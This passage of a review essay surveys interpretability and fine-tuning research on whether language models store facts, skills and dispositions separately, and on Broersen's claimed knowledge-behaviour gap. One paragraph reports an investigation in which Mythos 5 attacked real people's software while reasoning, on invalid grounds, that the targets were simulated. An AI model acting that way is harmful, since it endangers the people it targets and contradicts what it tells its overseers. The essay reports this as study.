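Resetting weights is more informative than freezing them. Freezing, like the edits that Peter Hase and colleagues made, shows only where a network can learn something, whereas the reset experiments start from a network that was free to use all its weights. They gave a similar result for the skill, with the network relearning breadth-first search fastest after a reset of the MLP layers and slowest after a reset of all the attention weights.

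The results gave less support to the idea that learning strings and tracing graphs are independent. After the network learned new strings, it could no longer trace a whole graph correctly, whichever weights the researchers had trained. It still chose 49% of the individual tokens correctly after MLP training, 23% after query-key training and almost none after value-output training.

### From random strings to real questions

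A random string is a poor stand-in for a fact because it has no meaning. No one can reword it or draw a conclusion from it. The network can only recite it, so its knowledge of the string is purely what Ryle called museum-possession.

Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the training on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with half a billion weights, using about 15,000 factual questions. For skills, they taught it to predict the output of short programs, to turn a conversation into a request to another piece of software, and to answer questions from a passage even when the passage contradicts what the model had learned earlier.

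The difference was much larger this time. MLP training taught the model 92.2% of the new facts, nearly as many as training the whole network (93.7%). Value-output training taught it 30.0% and query-key training 1.0%. On the program task, query-key and value-output training reached 29.4% and 29.2%, compared with 21.1% for MLP training. Attention training also did better than MLP training on the other two skills, by 11 to 14 points.

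The facts test repeated the training questions, so it again measured recitation. Qwen's MLP layers also contain many more weights than its attention layers, and the researchers didn't adjust for size here. This difference may explain part of the MLP layers' lead on facts, but it can't explain why they trailed on skills.

MLP training also caused more forgetting than value-output training, the reverse of the order in the small network. After learning to predict program output, the model kept 67.2% of its earlier factual answers when only the query-key weights were trained, 33.0% with only the value-output weights, and 6.8% with only the MLP weights. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks still draw on some stored facts, and so keep the access routes in use.

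Answering from the passage is the closest thing to a disposition in this experiment, because the model could often either copy the passage's answer or give the one it remembered, and training determined which it tended to do. Training the attention weights taught this tendency best, though training the MLP weights also reached 80.7%. When the MLP weights later learned new facts, the model kept most of its other two skills but lost more of this tendency. A plausible reason is that a newly memorized fact competes with the passage's answer.

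### Training one depth at a time

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, divided the network by depth, and they tested behavior directly. They invented 25 items for each of five kinds of learning:

- words, such as "daxel" for a bird;
- facts, such as that the capital of Norvessa is Lumo;
- behavioral policies, such as asking who an email is for when the user hasn't said;
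- causes, such as a valve that lowers the temperature when it opens;
- procedures, such as a device that is ready only after setup, activation and verification.

They taught these to Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, placing the corrections either in all 32 layers or in a block of eight early, middle or late layers. Each item had eight or ten training examples, enough for training in all layers to work well. Acquisition is the model's accuracy on direct and reworded prompts, and transfer is its accuracy in new kinds of situations. Boundedness is its accuracy on similar prompts where the lesson doesn't apply. For instance, a model that has learned to ask for a missing recipient shouldn't ask when the user requests an email to Maya.

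| Layers trained | Policies: acquisition | Policies: boundedness | Facts: acquisition | Facts: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 82.0% |
| Early | 84.1% | 73.1% | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Middle | 88.0% | 85.8% | 38.0% | 35.3% |
| Late | 93.1% | 64.2% | 52.1% | 63.1% |

Training only the late layers taught the policies almost as well as training the whole network, but it taught only about half of the facts. Having fewer trainable weights doesn't explain this gap. When the researchers enlarged the late-layer corrections to have as many weights as the full set, late training reached 92.3% for policies and 50.1% for facts. Learning a new fact seems to require changes at several depths, which fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that recalling one fact takes around six to eight steps.

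Learning what a policy requires and learning when to apply it worked best in different layers. Training the late layers produced the right action most often, but the model also took that action in cases where it didn't apply. Training the middle layers was 21.6 points better at preventing this. A little of that lead came from a general tendency not to apply policies, since the middle-trained model wrongly failed to apply a policy in 9.3% of the cases that called for one, compared with 4.2% for the late-trained model.

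These results support a difference between facts and behaviors less firmly than the table suggests. Early layers alone learned 84.1% of the policies, so the policies did not depend on one particular part of the network. The model also only chose a label for each policy, such as "ask for recipient", and did not carry it out. That label describes an action that fits the situation, whereas nothing about the name Norvessa suggests Lumo. The facts may have been harder to learn in a few layers because they were arbitrary, and an arbitrary policy might have been similarly hard to learn. A lasting tendency to flatter, which shows up in free conversation on any topic, differs even more from choosing a label than carrying out a policy does.

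The late-layer advantage for facts also fits poorly with earlier findings. In tracing experiments, early MLP layers mattered most for recall in several models, and Yang and colleagues' edits carried over to rewordings best when made in early layers. However, the studies used different facts and training methods, and a model may not learn new facts most easily in the layers where it stores old ones.

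Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment on four more models, from the Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. In all five models, middle layers were better than late layers at withholding a policy, by 10 to 25 points, and late layers were better than early ones at transferring facts. Other patterns were less stable. Early layers learned new words better than late layers in four models, but in Qwen late layers did better by 47.7 points.

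The researchers measured how far training each block of layers fell short of training the whole network. The kind of learning explained 25.0% of the variation in these profiles, and the identity of the model explained 34.2%. The remaining 40.8% came from combinations of the two and from differences between training runs. Some of the model's share probably arose because the researchers chose the number of examples using Llama, and that number did not suit every model. Gemma learned only 51.2% of the causal rules with ten examples each but 92.7% with 24. Even so, where one model learns best is a weak guide to where another will, and Ramnauth and Scassellati say their results do not reveal separate modules.

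### Neurons for whole capabilities

The experiments on new learning don't show where a trained model stores what it has already learned. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied existing knowledge and concluded that capabilities can be localized in the network but individual facts cannot.

They first tested whether facts have a consistent location, using GPT-J and 1,000 facts from CounterFact, each worded five ways. The sets of knowledge neurons found for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3%. The top three layers from causal tracing overlapped by 32.7%, and the chains of components found by a third method overlapped by 7.2%. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer in 72.4% of cases, but zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it in 82.6%. However, this comparison covers only how often the probability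 fell, and the difference Dai and colleagues had found was in how far it fell.

For capabilities, Huang and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over a set of examples, such as 1,600 school math problems, and kept the neurons whose scores were far from the average. They ran this search separately on two subsets of the examples. In Llama 2 7B, the two resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 96.4% and made up about 0.14% of all MLP neurons.

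The 96.4% and the 37.3% are not comparable, because the search for a fact used one prompt at a time, while the search for a capability averaged over hundreds. If every problem's score contains random error, the error in an average over 800 problems is about 28 times smaller (the square root of 800). Two such averages can agree almost perfectly even if searches on any two single problems identify quite different neurons. A fair test would average over many wordings of one fact, or compare single math problems with each other.

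The follow-up experiments gave mixed results. Llama 2 7B solved none of the math problems before fine-tuning. After one round of fine-tuning that changed only the located neurons, it solved 24.5%, while fine-tuning the same number of random neurons left it at zero. But when the researchers zeroed the located neurons and fine-tuned all the others, the model reached 25.4%. The model could therefore learn math by changing only the located neurons, but it learned about as well without them. The located neurons had a clearer advantage for code, 54.3% against 44.4%.

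Erasing the located neurons cut accuracy on emotion recognition from 17.6% to 3.4%, and accuracy on code from 40.8% to 32.8%. Erasing random neurons barely changed either. The test couldn't measure an effect on math, since there was no accuracy to lose. The experiments show that some small groups of neurons matter more than others to a type of task, but they don't show that facts lack such groups. The trouble with rewordings fits Chen and colleagues' idea that neurons belong to a query more than to a fact.

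### Attention heads for skills

Attention heads give better evidence that skills have a place. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads on which one skill depends much more than others. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B one by one would take 1,024 runs of a benchmark. The researchers instead switched off different random groups of heads, recorded the score each time, and fitted

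score ≈ β₀ + x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + … + x₁₀₂₄φ₁₀₂₄

where φ₁ is 1 if the first head is off and 0 if it is on, and x₁ is the estimated effect of switching it off. The fitting method penalizes every x that isn't zero, so it leaves only a few heads with sizable effects. About 100 runs were enough.

Switching off the top five math heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy on school math problems by 40.6 percentage points and its average on four general tests by 1.0 point. In Qwen 2.5 7B, math accuracy fell 60.5 points and the general average again fell 1.0. Heads found using school math problems also mattered for bare arithmetic. Two heads accounted for most of the loss in Llama, and earlier work had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without them, the model may still be able to do arithmetic but fail to pick out the numbers it needs. Barez and colleagues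 caution that finding a component an ability depends on doesn't explain how the ability works.

One of the four general tests, MMLU, covers school and professional subjects, so the models lost a skill while probably keeping most of their factual knowledge. The reverse experiment gave less clear results. Bair and colleagues looked for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and in Llama 3.1 8B they found none whose removal did much damage. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head lowered scores on both the hazardous-knowledge test and MMLU to about 25%, the chance level for four-choice questions, while other abilities survived. The two tests share little except their multiple-choice format, so the head probably handles multiple-choice questions and doesn't store the knowledge. Elhelo and colleagues had also found components that serve one format.

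These heads are necessary for a skill but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. Many tasks also depend on a few shared heads. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 81.3 points on math and 37.9 on the general tests. On math problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. Someone who tested only math would have mistaken this head for one specific to math.

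The experiment closest to testing a behavior involved swearing. Removing five attention heads cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on prompts meant to elicit profanity by 80 points and its general scores by 0.5. The result doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to swear or the tendency to. The effect was also inconsistent in other models. In Qwen 2.5 14B the average loss was 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2 across three runs.

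Removing attention heads can also make a model more accurate. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) switched off up to three heads at a time in three models of about 3 billion weights. They chose the heads using one set of examples and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task, usually by one to three percentage points. SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic rose the most, from 70.4% to 83.5%.

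To explain how successful training could leave a harmful head in place, they analyzed a toy network that learns two tasks. Both tasks show it a number U, which is either 1 or −1. In task A, U is irrelevant. In task B, the answer includes 2U. If the network multiplies U by the same w in both tasks, the average squared errors are

task A: w²  task B: (w − 2)²

and the total is smallest at w = 1, where each task has an error of 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under their simplified training conditions, the network comes to handle U in one particular head. Removing that head sets w to 0, which lowers the error in task A to 0 and raises the error in task B to 4. So training found the best compromise, and removing a part of it still helped one task.

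They don't claim that the same mechanism operates in real language models. If a similar mechanism does, a model can have a skill and still score low on it because another part of the network interferes. The head in the toy network is neither a "task B head" nor a "head that harms task A", although an experiment on only one task would suggest one of these labels.

### Narrow weights and shared weights

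Jack Merullo and colleagues divided the weights in another way in 2025, according to how widely the model uses them. They relied on the curvature of the loss, a measure of how quickly the model's prediction errors grow when someone shifts the weights in a given direction. For a small shift δ away from a point where training has settled, the increase is approximately

½ δᵀHδ

where the matrix H holds the curvatures, averaged over many texts. Suppose one text in a million depends heavily on a certain direction, with a curvature of 1,000, and no other text uses it. Its average curvature is 0.001. A direction that every text uses, with a curvature of just 1, has an average of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore tends to put memorized material at the bottom and shared machinery at the top, without anyone labeling the texts.

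When Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of the weights, the models recited far less memorized text. They also got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied passage held up well. This is hard to fit into a division between facts and skills, because arithmetic is a skill but declined along with factual recall. The removal separated what a model uses narrowly from what it uses widely. By this logic, a habit that shows up in every conversation should depend on the widely used weights, and a refusal to discuss one particular person should depend on the narrowly used ones.

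### Separation by design

Developers can also impose a separation during training. For each training example, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. Gradient routing sets parts of the gradient to zero for chosen examples, so those examples can change only certain weights. The talk *Gradient Routing* describes confining what a model learns about trees to a couple of dimensions in an MLP layer.

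A later variant, selective gradient masking, reserves some weights for a topic and lets examples labeled with that topic update only those weights, which developers can then delete. It is less affected by labeling mistakes than removing the labeled texts from training, apparently because unlabeled texts on the topic also use the reserved weights. This hints that a network tends to build on weights that already handle a subject, but here developers chose those weights in advance.

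Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to modules that a developer can switch on and off. In one experiment, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language each had its own module. According to Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, deleting a module removed the capability about as well as never training on that material, with no loss of general performance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that the approach held in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and describes the research as preliminary.

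These modules separate one subject from another. A virology module contains both facts about viruses and whatever skills the virology texts teach, so it doesn't separate facts from skills, let alone from dispositions. The training program also created the boundaries, by blocking updates that would have crossed them. A transformer can evidently work well with its knowledge in compartments, but that isn't evidence that ordinary training, which blocks no updates, creates such compartments.

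## Can behavior change while knowledge stays the same?

Facts and dispositions can be independent without having separate modules, as in the two-weight network from the warfarin example, but this doesn't establish whether they can be independent in ordinary models. Post-training is a natural place to look for evidence, because it greatly changes how a model behaves toward users.

### Before and after post-training

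Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They located facts with a variant of causal tracing. Each test used two statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and the model had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. The researchers ran the false statement, replaced one activation with the matching one from the true statement, and computed

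log( P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) )

A high value means the verdict depends on information in that activation. Repeating the test at every layer and token position shows where the model processes the fact.

The maps for Llama's base and post-trained versions had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. One set held facts taken from the post-training data, so the match extends to facts that post-training mentioned. The correlations somewhat overstate the match, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, and shared zeros raise a correlation. Individual cells also differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

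The researchers also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Next they looked for a direction that marks truth. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as a probe. A probe from the base model classified the post-trained model's activations about as well as the post-trained model's own probe did (95.9% against 94.7% for statements about cities). Adding the direction to the activations could also turn a verdict of FALSE into TRUE. With D for P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements was

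(D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

If D rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83. In the post-trained models, the effects of the base model's direction and their own directions differed by at most 0.04. But the direction tied to refusing requests differed between base and post-trained models, and the base model's version mostly failed to control refusal in the post-trained models.

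Post-training also changes how confident a model is, but the cause remains unknown. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which make next-token probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order, and found largely the same ones in base and post-trained models.

The truth direction is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers measured it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes TRUE or FALSE, so it may partly encode which word comes next. The maps are averages, which can hide the loss of particular facts. Still, Yona and colleagues found that famous names mostly kept their cells through post-training in Qwen2.5, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini kept its test scores after learning to refuse misleading drug requests. These results are fairly good evidence that training can change a model's behavior a lot while leaving its access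 to well-known facts intact.

### Understanding French without writing it

A more drastic way to change behavior is to suppress part of the activations while the model runs. Sparse autoencoders make it possible to choose which part. They turn an activation vector h into a long list of numbers,

a(h) = σ(Wh + b)

where W and b come from separate training. Each number gives the strength of one feature, a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes the autoencoders for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They set a feature to zero if it falls below a threshold, which leaves only hundreds active out of tens of thousands or more.

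*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study, reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French. The model still understood French, and its score on the general test MMLU did not fall substantially. The study concludes that the ability to understand French and the propensity to generate it are "mechanistically decoupled".

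Earlier work also found features that control the language of the output. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer switched the output of Gemma models from English to another language with up to 90% success. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing a language's features made models worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on other languages.

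It is less clear that the French result separates knowledge from a disposition. If the altered Gemma still writes French when asked directly, it has a disposition, like a bilingual person who prefers to answer in English. If it can't write French even when the task demands it, it lacks a skill, like someone who can read French but not write it. In that case, the feature is part of a route that carries knowledge of French to the output, and suppressing it blocks the route. Similarly, suppressing a feature that controls the word "bleeding" could end a model's warnings about warfarin along with its correct answers, though the model might still leave aspirin out of a treatment plan.

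The study calls such interventions shallow because they bias a model's output without changing its knowledge, and it raises the question of whether fine-tuning does the same. The behavior stopped while comprehension remained, which supports the view that behavior can change independently of knowledge. It also means that developers can't rely on suppression to remove knowledge. The autoencoder also limits this evidence because it never reconstructs the activations exactly. *Language Defaults Before Content* points out that no change to a feature can affect what the autoencoder leaves out, and some of the surviving comprehension may depend on that remainder.

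### Learning in one style and answering in another

In both cases so far, the model had its knowledge before anyone changed its behavior. Another experiment from 2026 tested whether a model that learns something while behaving in one way can use that knowledge while behaving in another. Inoculation prompting, a method of prompting a model to show an unwanted behavior during training so that it won't do so in normal use, depends on the answer.

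The researchers trained models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on three tasks:

- Recent facts: 1,429 questions about events in 2024.
- Table lookup: one table gives each Greek letter a number and another gives each number a color. The model sees two letters, and has to subtract the smaller number from the larger and name the color of the result. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model must learn that step from examples. The tables change every time, so it can't memorize answers.
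- Chess: puzzles with a known best continuation.

The researchers paired the tasks with styles of answering: bold or plain text, hedged or confident wording, and step-by-step reasoning or a bare answer. Each model learned two tasks at once in opposite styles, for example table lookup in bold and recent facts in plain text. They then asked for each task in the other style and measured the performance gap, which is 0 if the model does equally well in both styles and 1 if it can't do the task at all in the new style.

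Changing the cosmetic style barely affected gpt-oss-120b's recall of recent facts and only slightly worsened its table lookup. Removing reasoning had a larger effect. When the model had learned the facts while reasoning in writing, it struggled to answer the same questions immediately, and the gap between the two ways of answering grew steadily during training. The questions were simple and shouldn't need reasoning, so the model had apparently come to rely on the extra text. This fits the finding by Elhelo and colleagues that written reasoning gives Gemma 2 another route to a fact. Whether a model reasons is therefore a different kind of behavior from whether it uses bold type, because reasoning affects how the model arrives at an answer.

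On chess, there was a substantial gap even with bold type and hedging. Performance in the unpracticed style started to fall after about 5,000 training steps. Harder skills may become more closely tied to the style in which a model learns them, though chess also differs from the other tasks in other ways, such as answer length.

The near-complete transfer of facts may be overstated. Only about half of the 2024 questions concerned events after gpt-oss-120b's training data ended, so the model may already have known some of the answers. The test also requires the model to change style on request, which it did less and less as training continued. If the model answers in bold when a prompt requests plain text, the gap between styles can look too small. The researchers dropped results once the model followed fewer than half of the requests. On chess, this left almost no results for reasoning and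 only about 1,000 training steps of results for bold type, because the model had started to tie each style to a task and ignore the prompt. Linking the styles to named characters first didn't help.

All three tasks were toy problems, and the researchers trained only on sample answers. Developers mostly teach new skills by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and might link skills to styles differently. A style requested in a prompt is also a weak proxy for a disposition, because a disposition affects behavior without being requested.

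### Broersen's disconnect

If knowledge can survive such changes in conduct, perhaps it never guided the conduct in the first place. The philosopher Jan Broersen takes this view. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues as follows:

1. Chatbots have knowledge in roughly the sense that books do, because what they state usually reflects how the world is.
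2. An agent acts on its knowledge only if some mechanism makes its behavior depend on that knowledge, so that different knowledge would usually lead to different behavior.
3. Chatbots learn by predicting tokens, and nothing in this process connects what a text states with how the text behaves.
4. Developers could therefore train a chatbot on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but contain only correct games. It would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones.
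5. So when an ordinary chatbot's statements and conduct agree, the agreement is only a correlation. It comes from the human authors of the training text, who did act on what they knew.

Broersen thinks more training hides the disconnect between what a network says and what it does without removing it. He makes an exception for telling the truth, where the statement is the behavior. He expects the disconnect to be most visible in ethical conduct, which he considers the hardest pattern to learn. He thinks training on human feedback makes it worse, because the people who mark down a harmful answer may have moral reasons, but those reasons never enter the network. Its ethical behavior and its statements about ethics then come from different sources.

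The fourth step doesn't support the fifth. A chatbot trained on contradictory texts would have no link between the rules it states and the moves it makes, but one trained on consistent texts might, because a link could help it predict those texts. Training matters a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the same network could use the same facts far better after one kind of training than after another.

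The second step suggests a good test, which Slocum and colleagues have in effect run. They trained models on documents claiming that bakers use 450°F for cakes, and the models' oven code and safety advice mostly changed to match. The models' behavior depended on a claim they had learned from prose. Broersen could answer that the documents taught the models patterns of talk about hot ovens, but the tasks were quite unlike the documents, and the dependence is what matters by his own criterion.

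The results on post-training and French don't show a disconnect between knowledge and behavior either. A developer can delete a rule for giving warnings and keep the list of dangerous drugs that triggered it, but the warnings depended on that list while the rule was in place. The results concern whether training can change behavior without changing knowledge, while Broersen's claim is about what drives the behavior.

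He concedes in a footnote that when a developer's hidden prompt tells a chatbot how to behave, its behavior does rest on stated knowledge, although he objects that it obeys only because it has learned the pattern of obeying. This concession covers much of what current models do, because a model that reasons in writing puts statements into its own context and then continues from them.

### Acting on stated knowledge

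Broersen's main example is a chatbot that recites the rules of chess perfectly and then makes an illegal move. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured how often models make illegal moves in 500 common positions from master games, 500 positions reached by random legal moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. The table gives the share of illegal moves for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

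| Model | Common positions | After random moves | Pieces placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in every position, so a player who applied them reliably shouldn't break them far more often on a strange board. The results therefore support Broersen, at least for models that answer without much reasoning. Claude's figures understate its grasp of the rules, because Pleiss and colleagues counted unreadable answers as illegal, and these made up nearly half of its illegal moves.

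Reasoning reduced GPT-5's share of illegal moves on boards with randomly placed pieces, from at least 70% with minimal reasoning to at most 30% with moderate reasoning. The second figure follows from its average loss of 299 points, since each illegal move counted as a 1,000-point loss. All of these models now have successors, for which the results may not hold.

Some illegal moves may also come from misreading the board. The models received each position as a line of letters and numbers, and a player who loses track of a bishop can make an illegal move despite knowing how bishops move. But misreading can't explain every illegal move, because according to *LLM CHESS* (2025), models sometimes chose a move that wasn't on a list of legal moves they already had.

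*Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model writes out the correct algorithm for a problem but can't carry it out. Having the model write the algorithm as a program, which other software then runs, avoids the problem. The model's stated knowledge is therefore good enough to produce the right behavior, but the network lacks a reliable way to execute it.

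Models can also define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, since superseded, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit an example correctly. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

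Applying a definition is a skill, so these failures concern whether knowing facts gives a model the skills to use them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, came closer to testing what guides an action. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate the position encoded in the agent's activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given those estimates, minus the expected value of the move the agent made.

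Suppose the activations imply a 75% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 25% chance that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 2 in A and 0 in B, and moving right is worth 0 in A and 4 in B. On average, moving up is worth 1.5 and moving right is worth 1, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.5 between the value of the better move and the value of the move it made.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before written reasoning to 0.268 after it. The inferred values are a weak point. On held-out positions, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning, where guessing among four moves would get 25%, and 45.2% after it. Some of the drop in the gap may therefore come from more accurate inferred values. In three cases that the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way anyway.

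Their other test doesn't depend on the inferred values. When they transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Editing activations during reasoning gave them much less control over the move. This fits Broersen's concession about prompts, since written reasoning steered the model more reliably than changes to its internal states did. But the written text isn't a complete record of the choice. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a move, the model's preferred move had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

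A model's activations can also help predict when it will fail to act. In the medical cases that Basu and colleagues gave to Qwen 2.5 7B, a second measure of the activations ranked a hazard the model would flag above one it would miss 81.4% of the time. So the activations before a miss already differed somewhat from those before a flag, even though the first probe could detect the hazard in both.

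A mismatch can also arise because a model gives different accounts of the same situation. The UK's AI Security Institute investigated a test in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack real people's software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often attacked in replays of situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. While attacking, it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. Its attacks therefore contradicted its answer to the direct question but were consistent with its reasoning. This is a serious failure, but the behavior doesn't look disconnected from everything the model states.

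People, too, often act against the values they profess. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values such as security and benevolence, then dilemmas from Reddit in which each option expressed a different value. The correlation between professed and chosen values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Both figures are low partly because the measures are noisy: when the same dilemma came up twice, people chose the same option only 69.4% of the time. The dilemmas were also other people's, so choosing an option was closer to giving advice than to acting.

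Models' behavior is also hard to judge from their descriptions of themselves, which seem to reflect a general picture of how AI systems behave. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's description of its own behavior agreed only weakly with what it did (+0.24), while other models' descriptions of themselves matched that model's behavior better (+0.35). This fits Broersen's view that chatbots have no introspective access to their own actions.

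Broersen anticipates the comparison with people and replies that a person who notices such a contradiction gives reasons for it and then changes either the belief or the conduct, whereas a chatbot apologizes because it was trained to. None of these studies tested whether a model resolves a contradiction when someone points it out. A chatbot may correct itself within a conversation, but the correction exists only in its activations. Its weights stay fixed, so a new conversation begins with the old contradiction unless developers retrain the model or the software includes the correction in the prompt.

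## Can reading about a behavior make a model behave that way?

Post-training can change what a model does and leave most of its knowledge alone. Researchers have also tried the reverse, training a model on statements about a behavior, without examples of it, to see whether the model adopts it. People often learn behaviors this way. For example, someone who reads that guests in a certain country take off their shoes at the door can do so on a first visit. A language model trained on the same sentence has only practiced predicting the words in it, and it isn't obvious why that practice should affect anything else the model does.

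Slocum and colleagues' models acted on a false claim about cake temperatures, but that claim was about the world. Going from reading a description of a behavior to behaving that way is a further step.

### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. Pangolin answers in German, Raccoon replies to an adjective with its opposite, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its calling code, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, a base model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, on the descriptions alone. They then gave it a chatbot's name and a question, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The prompt for Pangolin was in English and did not mention German,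 so a model that replied in German was using information from its training that was absent from the prompt. This is called out-of-context reasoning.

In the first attempt, GPT-3 was trained on 300 identical copies of each description. It then behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, some as loose as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Adding sample replies from three chatbots that were not part of the test raised it further, but the sample replies didn't help without the paraphrases. Repeating a sentence word for word seems to teach a model little more than how to complete that sentence.

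Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families, partly because they are better at the tasks themselves, even when the description is in the prompt. But with enough training data, even the smallest models could recall the descriptions about as well as the largest, and they still improved much less at acting on them. For example, a small model could state that Pangolin answers in German but still use English when answering as Pangolin.

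A harder version of the test replaced the chatbot's name with a phrase such as "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine one training document, which described Pangolin as a product of the company Latent, with another, which described Pangolin as answering in German. The best score was 9%.

In the last experiment, the description mattered a great deal. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA 7B to write film reviews, with the reward

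R = s + 10g

where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and g is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and didn't ask for German. Models that had earlier read about Pangolin were writing 88% of their reviews in German after 500 steps, and their average reward was 9.16. Models trained on the same documents minus those about Pangolin never discovered the bonus and stayed near 0.95. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces. If a description raises the chance of a German review from one in a million to one in a hundred, a run of a few thousand reviews will probably contain German only in the second case, and training will do the rest.

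After this training, the model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. The fact about Pangolin had helped the model find the behavior, but answering in German no longer depended on that fact.

These models are old, and GPT-3 could easily do most of the tasks when asked. It could already write German, so the descriptions only had to select an existing skill.

### Descriptions against demonstrations

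*Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tests which a model follows when a description says one thing and examples suggest another. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations in which the assistant refused medical advice ("How can I deal with an ear that's infected?") but gave advice about objects such as a broken chair. The training data also included statements, in 200 different phrasings, that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that never appeared in the conversations.

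Helpful replies always began with "Sure" and refusals with "Sorry", so the researchers could measure the effect of the statements as

log( P(Sure) / P(Sorry) ) with the statements − log( P(Sure) / P(Sorry) ) without them

and they reversed the sign for objects about which the statements called for a refusal. The average effect was 0.58, with a margin of error of 0.36. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, the statements nearly doubled the odds of getting advice. A model that gave advice 1% of the time would now give it just under 2% of the time. (Meinke and Evans put the second figure at 3%, which would take an effect of about 1.1.) On either figure the model went on refusing almost every time.

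Researchers also tested models of several sizes on a task about schoolteachers. The examples were short profiles in which, for instance, 80% of European teachers were men. The examples left out one European country, whose teachers the statements described as nearly all women. A model that followed the examples would make 20% of that country's teachers women, and one that followed the statements would make it about 90%. The effect of the statements was 0.31 for a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion weights and 0.52 for the one with 175 billion. The largest effect, 1.46, was in Llama 2 7B. Starting from 20%, an effect of 0.52 would raise the share of women to about 30%, and an effect of 1.46 would raise it to about 52%. Having over 400 times as many weights therefore made a modest difference within the GPT-3 family, smaller than the difference between families.

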